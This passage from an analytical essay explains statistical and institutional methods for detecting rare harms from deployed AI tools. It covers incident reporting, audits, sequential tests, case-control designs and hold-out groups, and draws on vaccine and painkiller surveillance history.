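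Press coverage can make the number of reports misleading even when exposure stays the same. Suppose the fraud tool ruins 100 families in one year and 5% of them complain. A newspaper then prints the story of one family, and the department partly fixes the fault. The next year the tool ruins 50 families, but 20% of them now know what happened and complain. Complaints rise from five to ten even though half as many families were ruined.

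Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate exposure from harm. Analysts first define a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate exposure and harm for two periods and compare how fast each has grown. If exposure has grown faster than harm, harm per use has fallen, and they call the trend "mitigating". If harm per use is rising and exposure isn't falling, they call it "escalating". When the data are too poor to tell, they label the question "unclassifiable".

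Data on self-driving cars show how the number of reported incidents can rise while the incident rate falls. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven grew from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. An official looking only at the number of crashes would have concluded that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

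Wrongful arrests after face recognition proved impossible to classify. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found entries covering six such arrests in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union's list has two cases in each year. The harm may therefore have more than doubled or not changed. Nobody has a full count of searches by state and local police, so Mengesha and colleagues instead estimated the share of jurisdictions that use the software. Their estimate rose from 24% in 2022 to 27% in 2024, but the 2024 figure could be anywhere from 20% to 41%.

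It was right not to force an answer from such data, but the framework has two weaknesses that matter for rare harms. It assumes that reporting biases stay about the same between periods, but a newspaper story can easily change them. It also compares totals for whole periods, so a faulty update that ruins thousands of families in March and is gone by April may look like a slight upward trend. The framework is for interpreting reports of a harm that somebody has already noticed, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it won't identify new ways in which AI causes harm.

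The OECD uses a different denominator, the total number of AI-related events in the news. According to its monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of that total, but *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the same data, reports that the share has remained stable. This denominator corrects for the media's growing interest in AI, but not for how many people use it. An agency that runs a system often has much better figures. According to one of the OECD's entries, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a six-month trial at London railway stations and had one false match. That rate, roughly two per million, could not have been calculated from news stories alone.

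### Designing a reporting system for a department

Dai and colleagues propose that reports should concern one particular system, that somebody should analyse the reports together as they arrive, and that the organisation in charge should act when they reveal a problem. They know of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI. They contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. The bank must respond, so the individual often gets an answer. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing them as a whole.

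Reports can also reveal that a harm is concentrated in one group. Suppose a group makes up 1% of claimants but 10% of those who complain of false accusations. Its members are then 11 times as likely to complain as other claimants. If they are at most three times as likely to report the same harm, false accusations must be at least about 3.7 times as common among them. Dai and colleagues describe a statistical test that relies on this kind of assumption and repeats the comparison as reports arrive. The result may be wrong if the assumption is, and groups who distrust the government may report much less often than others.

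Who runs the scheme also matters. The tool's supplier can repair a fault quickly but may prefer not to disclose it. An independent body can apply public pressure but may see only the reports. The department can link complaints to its own case records and demand changes from the supplier, but it may not want to publish evidence of its own mistakes. The department could reasonably collect the reports and give an auditor or ombudsman full access to them.

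Officials who use the tool every day are well placed to notice faults. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system where doctors send written comments about an AI tool that takes notes during appointments, and researchers group the comments to find recurring errors that could endanger patients. But an official who accepted a false accusation without opening the file has a reason not to mention it. Aviation's approach to reporting partly solves this problem. Bommasani and colleagues explain that NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator, and that some reporting schemes protect people from punishment to encourage them to come forward. Confidentiality might not have been enough in Australia, where compliance officers did warn their managers about Robodebt.

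Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. They acknowledge that people often fail to report even when the law obliges them to, as with reactions to vaccines. They also advise starting with a narrow set of clearly defined harms, because schemes that accept everything can bury serious reports under trivial ones. That advice conflicts with the main advantage of passive surveillance, its ability to reveal harms nobody has defined. A department could avoid the conflict by requiring staff to report a short list of severe events, such as a withdrawn fraud accusation, while letting the public describe anything in their own words.

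They also raise the possibility of exempting developers from compulsory reporting if the developers have tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary of the results. This would encourage testing, which helps find common faults, but it would be risky for rare harms. Tests can easily miss a fault that ruins one family in 10,000, and an exempt developer would have no duty to report that fault when it appeared.

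## Active surveillance of the full caseload

A department keeps a record of every decision, so it can search those records for harm without waiting for somebody to report a fault. The obstacle is the time it takes to read the files, because when a harm is rare, nearly all of them will show nothing.

### Random and targeted audits

Suppose the welfare department makes a million decisions a year with its tool, and 100 of them are severe errors. If auditors reopen 1,000 decisions at random, they will find an average of 0.1 of these errors, and about nine times out of ten they will find none.

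Auditors can find more errors by looking where errors are more likely. Suppose they flag 10,000 decisions, or 1% of the caseload, perhaps because a family lost its whole income or the official spent less than a minute on the file. If 80 of the 100 errors are among those 10,000, auditors who reopen 1,000 of them should find about eight.

Eight errors in 1,000 files is 80 times the true overall rate, so the auditors have to reweight what they find. Each file counts for more if it had a small chance of selection:

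estimated errors = sum, over the errors found, of 1 ÷ (chance of selecting that file)

Each flagged file had a one in ten chance of selection, so under the Horvitz–Thompson estimator the eight errors represent 80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35 to 160. The estimate leaves out the 20 errors among the other 990,000 decisions because those decisions had no chance of selection.

To cover the unflagged decisions, the auditors could also reopen 1,000 of them at random. About 98% of the time they would find no errors, and their estimate for the whole caseload would stay near 80. The rest of the time they would find one, which would count as 990, and the estimate would rise to about 1,070. The estimates would be right on average, but each one would be somewhat too low or far too high. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 1,000 is compatible with almost 3,000 errors outside the flagged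 group. To lower that upper limit to 100, the auditors would need a clean sample of 29,700.

The small random sample is still worth having because a purely targeted audit could miss every case of a fault that nobody thought to flag, such as the tool merging the records of people with similar names. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would reveal this fault if it affected one decision in 100, though probably not if it affected one in 10,000.

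### Audits that governments already run

American states have audited random samples of their unemployment benefit payments for decades. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that investigators reconstruct each sampled claim using information from claimants, employers and others. Since 2001 the states have also sampled denials. This unusual practice is valuable because an agency that audits only payments will not find the people it wrongly refused.

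Each state's samples are small. The U.S. Department of Labor sets them at 360 payments a year in the ten smallest states and 480 elsewhere, and states review 150 denials of each of three types. A state that found no mistakes in 150 denials could rule out only an error rate above 2%. Nationally, investigators completed about 23,000 reviews of denials for the 2024 figures. If every state had the same fault, that would be enough to have a good chance of noticing an error that affects one denial in 10,000. But states run their own systems, so a fault may be confined to one state.

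The programme covered Michigan while MiDAS was falsely accusing people of fraud, but according to accounts of that failure, claimants, lawyers and the state auditor exposed it. One possible reason is that the programme samples current payments and denials, which may not include accusations about benefits paid long before. The investigators also don't follow claimants after the sampled week, so they would not learn that a wrongly refused claimant had lost a home.

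*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service audits tax returns that look suspicious and also examines about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line. The agency uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax people underpay. The researchers used past audit data to simulate what would happen if it audited only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and used a model to estimate underpayment on the rest. The resulting estimates were substantially biased, but including even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias.

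They propose a compromise in which riskier returns have a higher chance of selection, but auditors still select most returns by lottery, with known odds. This suits an outcome like unpaid tax, which is common and varies in size. It helps less with rare errors outside the high-risk group, for which the estimate is still either zero or enormous. Random tax audits also burden honest people, whereas a department that audits its own decisions mostly burdens its staff, so it has less reason to keep the random sample small.

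The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already adds random cases to those flagged by a live machine-learning tool. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a system used to detect fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first benefit payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Officials review the requests that the model scores as high-risk together with a random control group, and DWP does not tell them which are which, so they cannot reject a request merely because the model flagged it. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection.

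The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) counts a referral as correct if an official then denies the advance, so a wrongful refusal improves the model's score. A second team could look for wrongful refusals by reopening a random sample of refused applications. DWP also reports that the median delay for legitimate applicants whom the model flagged was one day, but the median would be the same if one applicant in a hundred waited two months. The monitoring did find that the model referred non-UK nationals and some age groups more often without a matching rise in confirmed fraud, and DWP decided to retrain the model.

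### Counting harms as they occur

Some harms can be detected from existing records without reopening any files. Suppose that, in past years, an average of one claimant a month became homeless within 90 days of a fraud investigation. Four months after the tool's launch, the department would have expected four such cases but has recorded 12. If the rate had not changed, the probability of 12 or more would be about 0.0009 under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

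That probability is correct only if the department had planned to look once, after four months. Looking every month raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many outcomes does. If the department tested each month's cases separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year could reach 46%. Testing the running total each month gives a lower chance, because successive totals share most of their cases, but it is still far above 5%.

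Sequential tests solve this problem. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares how probable the counts are if the risk has risen with how probable they are if it has not, and continues until the ratio crosses a limit. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that the analyst must specify the size of the rise in advance, such as a doubling. Researchers on the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US project that monitors vaccines through health records, use a version that takes whichever rise fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for the logarithm of the ratio. If c is the number of cases seen so far and μ the number expected, and c is larger than μ, then

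LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

Analysts compare this number with a limit that keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period, however often they check. If the department plans to stop monitoring once the expected number of cases reaches 20, the limit is 3.63.

| Month | Cases expected so far | Cases seen so far | Probability for a single planned look | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
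| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.01 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.0009 | 5.18 |

An analyst who did not correct for the repeated looks would have raised the alarm in month 3, one month earlier than under the sequential test. In month 4, 11 cases would have been enough for the sequential test, compared with nine for a single planned look, so looking every month raises the number of cases required only modestly.

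Unless the analyst sets a minimum number of cases, the test can signal after a single case if it comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva show that requiring between three and six cases before a signal can raise the power and shorten the average wait, because the analyst can then use a lower limit later.

For a harm that affects one claim in 10,000, their tables imply that a department with a million claims a year would have a 92% chance of detecting a doubling, on average within about 25 days. By then about 14 families would have been harmed, seven of them because of the tool. The trial described earlier needed 470,000 claims, or almost six months, to detect the same doubling.

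### When the expected number is wrong

The test is this fast because it treats the old rate as known, so no claims have to go into a control group. If the old rate is wrong, the test can be badly misleading. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink's researchers tried their method on an old whooping cough vaccine known to cause more seizures than its replacement. The newer vaccine looked worse in their data because recorded seizures had risen strongly over the years, probably because the health systems were collecting more data.

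More data can make the problem worse. Suppose a recession raises homelessness among claimants by 10% and the tool has no effect. By the time the department expects 1,000 cases, it will have seen about 1,100. The LLR is then 4.84, which exceeds the limit of 4.32 for surveillance of that length, so the department would probably attribute the extra cases to the tool.

Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured how large such errors can be. They took 93 outcomes that a flu vaccine should not affect, such as a bruised toe, and checked whether surveillance would link them to the vaccine. Comparisons with the previous year's rates produced errors that varied widely and usually made the vaccine look harmful. They then used the spread of these errors to adjust the test for the outcomes of interest. In their example,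 this adjustment mattered more than the one for repeated looks at the data.

A welfare department could do the same with outcomes that a fraud tool should not affect, such as treatment for hay fever. The adjustment assumes that errors for homelessness resemble errors for hay fever, which is doubtful, since a recession affects homelessness much more than hay fever. Outcomes more closely related to poverty would be better controls, but the tool might affect those too.

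Officials also correct their records, which can remove the grounds for an earlier alarm. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example with four harmful events, each of which had a one in three chance of falling in the first four weeks after vaccination. If all four do, which has a probability of 0.012, their test signals. If somebody later discovers that one happened in week five, the probability of at least three in the first four weeks is 0.11, which would not have justified an alarm. They propose signalling limits that allow in advance for a specified number of such corrections. A department would need these if, for instance, courts often cancelled eviction orders after recording them.

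### Starting from the people who were harmed

Collecting details about everyone who did not suffer a rare harm is wasteful. In a case-control study, researchers instead start with people who suffered the harm, sample people who did not, and compare how often the tool handled each group's claims.

Suppose 100 families among a million claimants became homeless. Researchers find that officials had used the tool on 60 of them, and on 160 of 400 families who kept their homes. The odds ratio is

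(60 ÷ 40) ÷ (160 ÷ 240) = 2.25

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.4 to 3.5. For a rare harm, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so 500 files yield nearly the same estimate as all one million. With so few files, researchers have time to read each one closely and ask what the official saw on the screen. But officials may have used the tool mostly on claimants already in arrears, so researchers would still need to match claimants or adjust for such differences.

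Researchers also need to know which claims the tool handled. If the logs missed half of the tool's uses in each group, the odds ratio in the example would fall to 1.7. Without logs, the study would be impossible. CBS had this problem in the Netherlands, where its data did not show which parents a risk score had singled out. If the tool handles every claim, there are no claims handled without it to use as a comparison. Researchers would then have to compare claims with high and low scores, or claims handled by different versions of the tool, so the logs should also record scores and versions.

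Self-controlled designs need no comparison group, because researchers look only at people who suffered the harm and compare periods in the same person's life. Suppose 120 claimants had an emergency hospital admission in the 12 weeks after the tool flagged them. If the flag made no difference, about 40 admissions should fall in the first four weeks and 80 in the next eight. If there were 60 in each period, the weekly rate was twice as high in the first four weeks as in the next eight. Poverty and chronic illness cannot explain this difference, because they were present throughout.

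Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core Concepts*, a guide to self-controlled designs, that these designs control only for things that stay the same. Job loss might therefore bias the comparison if it both triggered the flag and made the claimant ill. The designs work best when the exposure is brief and the harm is sudden and has a precise date. A hospital admission fits, but an eviction after eight months of arrears does not. A tool that rescreens every claim each night also leaves no unexposed period to compare.

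The same guide describes a version that starts with the harm and looks back at earlier exposure. To test whether an antibiotic caused heart attacks, researchers checked whether patients had taken it in the 14 days before the attack more often than in 100 earlier periods of the same length. This method would be risky during the roll-out of an AI tool, because exposure rises over time. If officials used the tool on 20% of claims in spring and 40% in autumn, a harmless tool would appear to multiply the odds of an autumn eviction by 2.7. Researchers can correct for the trend by measuring it in people who were not evicted.

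None of these designs directly shows how many people a tool harms. An odds ratio of 2.25 could mean dozens of extra homeless families or thousands, depending on the size of the caseload and the number of cases.

### Keeping a control group after roll-out

The department could avoid many of these problems by leaving a random 5% of claims without the tool indefinitely. As in a trial, a recession or a change in record-keeping would affect both groups, and the comparison could continue long enough to reveal slow harms.

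Medical researchers have also proposed such groups, which they call hold-out sets, to keep risk scores accurate when they are retrained. Suppose a score correctly identifies pregnant women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure, and doctors prevent it with aspirin. Those women look healthy in the next year's data, so a score retrained on that data will underestimate the danger for similar women. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, therefore suggest retraining the score on data from a random group whose doctors never saw a score. They warn that people who received a score and happened to go untreated are not an adequate substitute. A retrained child-protection score could underestimate risk in the same way if visits from social workers had kept the highest-risk children safe.

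A hold-out set's small size limits its ability to detect rare harms. If the department handles a million claims a year and a harm normally affects one in 10,000, a 5% hold-out group would contain five cases a year. The department could reliably detect an increase in risk among the other 95% only if the risk nearly tripled. Holding out 10% would lower the smallest detectable increase to about 2.2 times the normal risk. Keeping the 5% group for five years would lower it to about 1.7 times, though the tool would have changed repeatedly by then. A child-protection authority with 3,000 referrals a year would hold out 150 children, too few to reveal any rare harm.

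Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate how large a hold-out set should be to keep a score accurate, but a set of that size may be too small for surveillance. They also show that the burden is relatively lighter in large populations. Under their assumptions, the total burden of a well-chosen set need not grow faster than the two-thirds power of the population, so a population eight times as large would bear about four times the burden.

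The ethical objection is that the control group loses whatever benefit the tool brings. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways of choosing its members. A random draw gives the best evidence but normally takes place without consent. Holding out whole hospitals or districts treats neighbours alike, but makes access to the tool depend on where people live. Asking for volunteers respects people's choices but produces an unrepresentative group. Chislett and colleagues argue that everyone may be worse off if nobody is held out, because an inaccurate score harms the whole population. But they say a hold-out set may be unjustifiable, even with volunteers, if its members could be seriously harmed.

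Withholding a fraud tool from a control group seems easier to justify than withholding a medical score. Claimants in the control group might wait longer for a decision, but they would not face the tool's false accusations, and the old procedure was acceptable until recently. Permanently withholding a child-protection score is harder to justify if the score protects the average child, as the Colorado trial suggests the score there did. An authority could withhold only middling scores, which social workers mostly ignored anyway, but it would then learn nothing about the children for whom a misleading score is most dangerous.

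### Using AI to check decisions

Human auditors are slow, so a department might ask a second AI system to check every decision. The checker will make mistakes too. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many machine judgements with a few human ones. In its simplest form the estimate is

error rate = checker's rate on the full set + (auditors' rate − checker's rate on the audited sample)

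Suppose the checker marks 2.0% of 100,000 decisions as wrong. Auditors reopen a random sample of 1,000 other decisions and find that 2.6% are wrong, but the checker marked only 2.1% of them as wrong. Adding the 0.5-point difference to the checker's 2.0% gives a corrected estimate of 2.5%. This estimate is right on average even if the checker is poor, and if the checker is good, it is more precise than an estimate from the auditors' sample alone. The researchers also add limits that keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often anyone looks at the results.

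The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed harms. If one decision in 10,000 is a severe error, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none, so the auditors would not discover it if the checker missed half of them. The method also monitors the average error rate since launch, which can conceal a sudden failure. If the rate were 1% for two years and a faulty update then raised it to 3%, the average would take eight months to reach 1.5%, even with perfect information. A department should restart the average after every update.

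Few organisations seem to do anything this systematic. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US drug and device regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. They want hospitals to test formally whether the patient population has changed, whether the tool has become less accurate, and whether its errors are concentrated in one group. They consider only predictive tools, and say monitoring is unsolved even for those.

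### Forecasting rare failures from tests

Developers can sometimes estimate how often a language model will fail before the failure affects anyone. Suppose a department wants to know whether an assistant will ever invent an appeal deadline. It could draft one letter for each of 1,000 test cases and find no errors, but this would tell it little about whether the error will ever occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each case by measuring the probability of failure. This can be done either by generating many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

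They then study the riskiest cases. If p is the expected failure probability of the worst case among n, they find that −ln p tends to follow a power law, shrinking by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 letters has a failure probability of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.001, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which means it is multiplied by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 letters should have a failure probability of about 2%. In practice, the researchers fit the power law to the ten riskiest test cases.

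Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among up to 90,000. Their forecasts of the worst case's probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the cases, was too low 72% of the time. A tenfold error is large for a minister who wants to know whether ten families or a hundred will be harmed, but the forecast can still show that a system may cause harm after launch even if testing found none.

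Researchers are also looking for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer attempts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two methods on small models. One searches for inputs that provoke the failure, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal numbers. Both beat random testing, and the search did better than extrapolation. Another approach divides the failure into stages. If one draft in 100 starts from the wrong date, and one in 100 of those states the wrong deadline, the overall rate is one in 10,000. Testers can estimate the rate at each stage from perhaps a thousand attempts, whereas they would need 30,000 complete letters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

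In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea by repeatedly shifting their effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to fail. They identify those answers from the model's internal state, which a department renting a model may be unable to see. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates miss real failures and overestimates waste auditors' time.

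These methods measure what a model writes, not whether an official believed it or a claimant lost money. They also require someone to define the failure beforehand and supply test cases that resemble real ones. If every test claimant has a steady job, the tests will not reveal failures involving irregular wages.

### Late outcomes and new versions

Surveillance can detect a harm only once it appears in the records. If an eviction typically comes eight months after a wrongly stopped payment, and the supplier updates the model monthly, the supplier will have updated it eight times by the time the first evictions appear.

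Active surveillance can watch for earlier signs of harm, but some are unreliable. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated delays of 30 to 180 days in learning which of about 590,000 card transactions were fraudulent. Monitoring the incoming data and the model's scores always detected a change in the kind of transactions arriving, but never a change in which transactions were fraudulent when they otherwise looked the same. Such monitoring would similarly miss the effect of a new law that let claimants keep small earnings from casual work. The claims would look the same, but a tool trained under the old law would start to flag innocent people. Audits of recent decisions would catch this sooner, because an auditor who knows the law can recognise a wrong decision without waiting for a harm such as eviction.

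*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends resetting alarm thresholds after each model update. This makes a new fault easier to see but discards evidence about faults that several versions share. If the department restarts its count with each monthly update, it expects about eight cases of a one-in-10,000 harm per version. Kulldorff and Silva's tables imply a 45% to 69% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate before the next version arrives, and an 88% to 99% chance of detecting a tripling. The department could also keep a long-running count to retain the evidence about shared faults.

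If the department tracks 20 outcomes and restarts each count for 12 versions a year, tests at the 5% level would produce up to 12 false alarms a year from a harmless tool. Investigating one a month seems manageable, provided staff do not learn to dismiss them. The department should also decide in advance which result will make it suspend the tool, since Robodebt continued for years after people warned about it. *CENTRY* (2026) observes that recent methods for monitoring AI continuously do not connect their alarms to any change in the system.

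### Missing records and privacy

The most severe harms are often recorded outside the agency that uses the AI. Hospitals record admissions, courts record evictions and councils record homelessness. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, hope that monitoring of health AI will eventually extend to patients' outcomes, but they expect privacy and the separation of data between organisations to make this difficult. In the Netherlands, officials needed a special law before they could link the list of victims of the benefits scandal to child-protection records.

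Information about claimants may be missing too. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered the question about it. Too few of the claimants its model flagged had answered, so age was the only legally protected characteristic it could check. The analysis would not have shown whether the model was wrongly flagging disabled people or an ethnic minority. Making the questions compulsory would supply the missing data, but people who already fear a false accusation may not want to tell a fraud department their ethnicity or religion.

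An independent statistics office could link the records and return only monthly totals, which are enough for a sequential test. But audits and case-control studies require someone to read the files of individual families, including many whom the tool never harmed.

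## Where medicine compared trials with surveillance

Medical researchers have run trials and surveillance on the same products for decades, so it is possible to check which method found a particular harm and how long it took. Around 2000, reports about individual patients helped to reveal that a vaccine caused a rare bowel obstruction. In the same period, such reports gave almost no warning that a painkiller nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and researchers established the increased risk in a trial.

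### A vaccine and a rare bowel obstruction

In the 1990s, severe diarrhoea caused by rotavirus killed about 600,000 young children a year worldwide. American regulators licensed the first rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, in August 1998. The US public health agency, the CDC, reported the results of the vaccine's earlier trials in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999). Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it, as did one of 4,633 infants in the control groups.

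The rate was more than twice as high among vaccinated infants, but six cases are weak evidence of a real difference. If the vaccine were harmless, at least five of the six cases would still fall among the vaccinated infants about 39% of the time, given the sizes of the groups. The manufacturer's package insert nevertheless listed the obstruction as a possible side effect. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) explains that the people who ran VAERS, the American reporting system, also created a search term for it.

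By early July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery, and all recovered.

These reports did not show an excess of cases. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by the start of June, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would develop the obstruction in the week after a dose by chance alone. VAERS had 11 such reports for infants vaccinated by then. But doctors report only some of the cases they see. If they had reported half, the true number would have been 22, which is more than CDC expected by chance.

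CDC therefore looked at hospital records too. Among infants vaccinated in the previous week, the obstruction occurred at a yearly rate of 314 per 100,000 in a northern Californian health system and 292 per 100,000 in Minnesota. The rate among unvaccinated infants in the Californian system was 45 per 100,000. But the high rates came from only one case in California and three in Minnesota, and the 95% confidence interval for the Californian risk ratio ran from 0.7 to 50.

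CDC recommended postponing vaccination anyway. Three weak sources of evidence agreed, and the next rotavirus season was still months away in most of the country, so waiting a few months for better data would do little harm.

The better data came from a case-control study covering 19 states, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001). The investigation began in May 1999, after only nine reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction. Yen and colleagues give the study's odds ratio as 21.7 for the period from 3 to 14 days after the first dose (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9). The vaccine caused about one extra obstruction per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and officials withdrew their recommendation to use it.

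At that rate, the 10,054 vaccinated infants in the original trials would have included about one extra case. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the effect would have needed about 860,000 infants per group if researchers had counted every obstruction over a year. If they had known to count only obstructions in the two weeks after the first dose, when few would occur without the vaccine, they would still have needed about 110,000 per group.

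### The trials that followed

American regulators required much larger trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines, with 60,000 to 70,000 infants each. If half of 60,000 infants receive a vaccine as risky as RotaShield, it should cause about three extra obstructions. If no cases occur, a trial that size can just about exclude such a risk by the rule of three.

Neither trial found a link, but surveillance after licensing found that both vaccines cause the obstruction, with roughly one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, each trial would have included at most two extra cases.

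Even surveillance did not settle this quickly. Researchers using the American Vaccine Safety Datalink found no increase in intussusception after one of the vaccines, RotaTeq, in data up to early 2010. A larger American programme later put its risk at 1.5 per 100,000, about a seventh of RotaShield's, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *intussusception and rotavirus vaccination*. Results also differed between countries. In Mexico the other vaccine, Rotarix, raised the risk fivefold in the week after the first dose, whereas in Brazil no increase was found until the second. One possible reason, according to Yen and colleagues, is that Brazilian infants received a different polio vaccine at the same time.

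These risks are small compared with the benefits. Yen and colleagues report estimates that, among one year's births in Mexico followed to age five, vaccination would prevent 663 deaths and cause two. The benefit also makes RotaShield's withdrawal harder to judge. Many experts wanted to test it further in poorer countries, where rotavirus killed far more children, but some of those countries were reluctant to try a product the United States had abandoned.

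### A painkiller and heart attacks

More than 80 million people took rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, between 1999 and 2004. In an early trial against an older painkiller, naproxen, heart attacks affected 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). Regulators had these results by June 2000, but the first interpretation was that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. A department that tests a new fraud tool only against its old one likewise cannot tell which tool is responsible for a difference in harm.

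A trial with a placebo group answered the question four years later, although it was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues describe it in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*. The researchers randomised 2,586 patients, and a committee that did not know who had taken which pill reviewed every possible heart attack, stroke or similar event caused by a blood clot. It confirmed 46 in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year. The risk ratio was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

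The two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months, so a one-year trial would probably have missed the harm, however many patients it enrolled. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004.

Individual reports gave almost no warning. Patadia and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects and found no report of a heart attack on rofecoxib before the last quarter of 2003. The reports passed the usual threshold for a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. About 93% of the 2,422 reports eventually in the database concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal, but people sent them in only after the risk became public.

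Health records could have revealed the harm much sooner. Patadia and colleagues searched European databases covering 30 million people and found a strong association from the third quarter of 2000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) found one in British records within two years of the drug's launch with a self-controlled design, and within three years with a case-control design.

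These studies probably make early detection look easier than it would have been. The researchers already knew which drug and which illness to examine, whereas an analyst in 2000 would have had to find this pair among thousands, and many other pairs would have raised false alarms. The early estimates were also too high. The first European risk ratio was 4.5 and the first British one was 3.9, about twice the ratio in the placebo trial. The European method did not correct for other differences between patients, and Moslemzadeh and colleagues warn that rising prescriptions can inflate the result of their self-controlled design. Still, an exaggerated warning in 2001 would have been useful if it had prompted the right trial.

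### Why reports worked better for the vaccine

A doctor who sees one patient cannot compare rates. The doctor can only judge whether the product is a likely cause of this patient's illness. If the product multiplies the risk by RR, the excess share of cases among people who use it is

share = 1 − 1 ÷ RR

| | RotaShield | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Bowel obstruction | Heart attacks, strokes and other clots |
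| Normal rate | About 1 per 100,000 infants a week | 78 per 10,000 patients a year |
| Extra cases | 1 per 10,000 infants | 72 per 10,000 patients a year |
| Risk ratio | 21.7, from 3 to 14 days after the first dose | 1.92 |
| Excess share of cases among users | 95% | 48% |
| Main trial evidence | 5 cases against 1, not significant | 46 cases against 26, significant |
| Reports | Led to an investigation within nine months | Passed the signal threshold after withdrawal |

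When an infant developed the obstruction a week after the first dose of RotaShield, the vaccine was almost certainly the cause. A heart attack in a 70-year-old taking rofecoxib was harder to attribute, because there was about an even chance that the drug had played no part, and arthritis, age and smoking were all better-known explanations. But because heart attacks are common, a trial of fewer than 2,600 people included enough of them to reveal the difference in heart attack rates.

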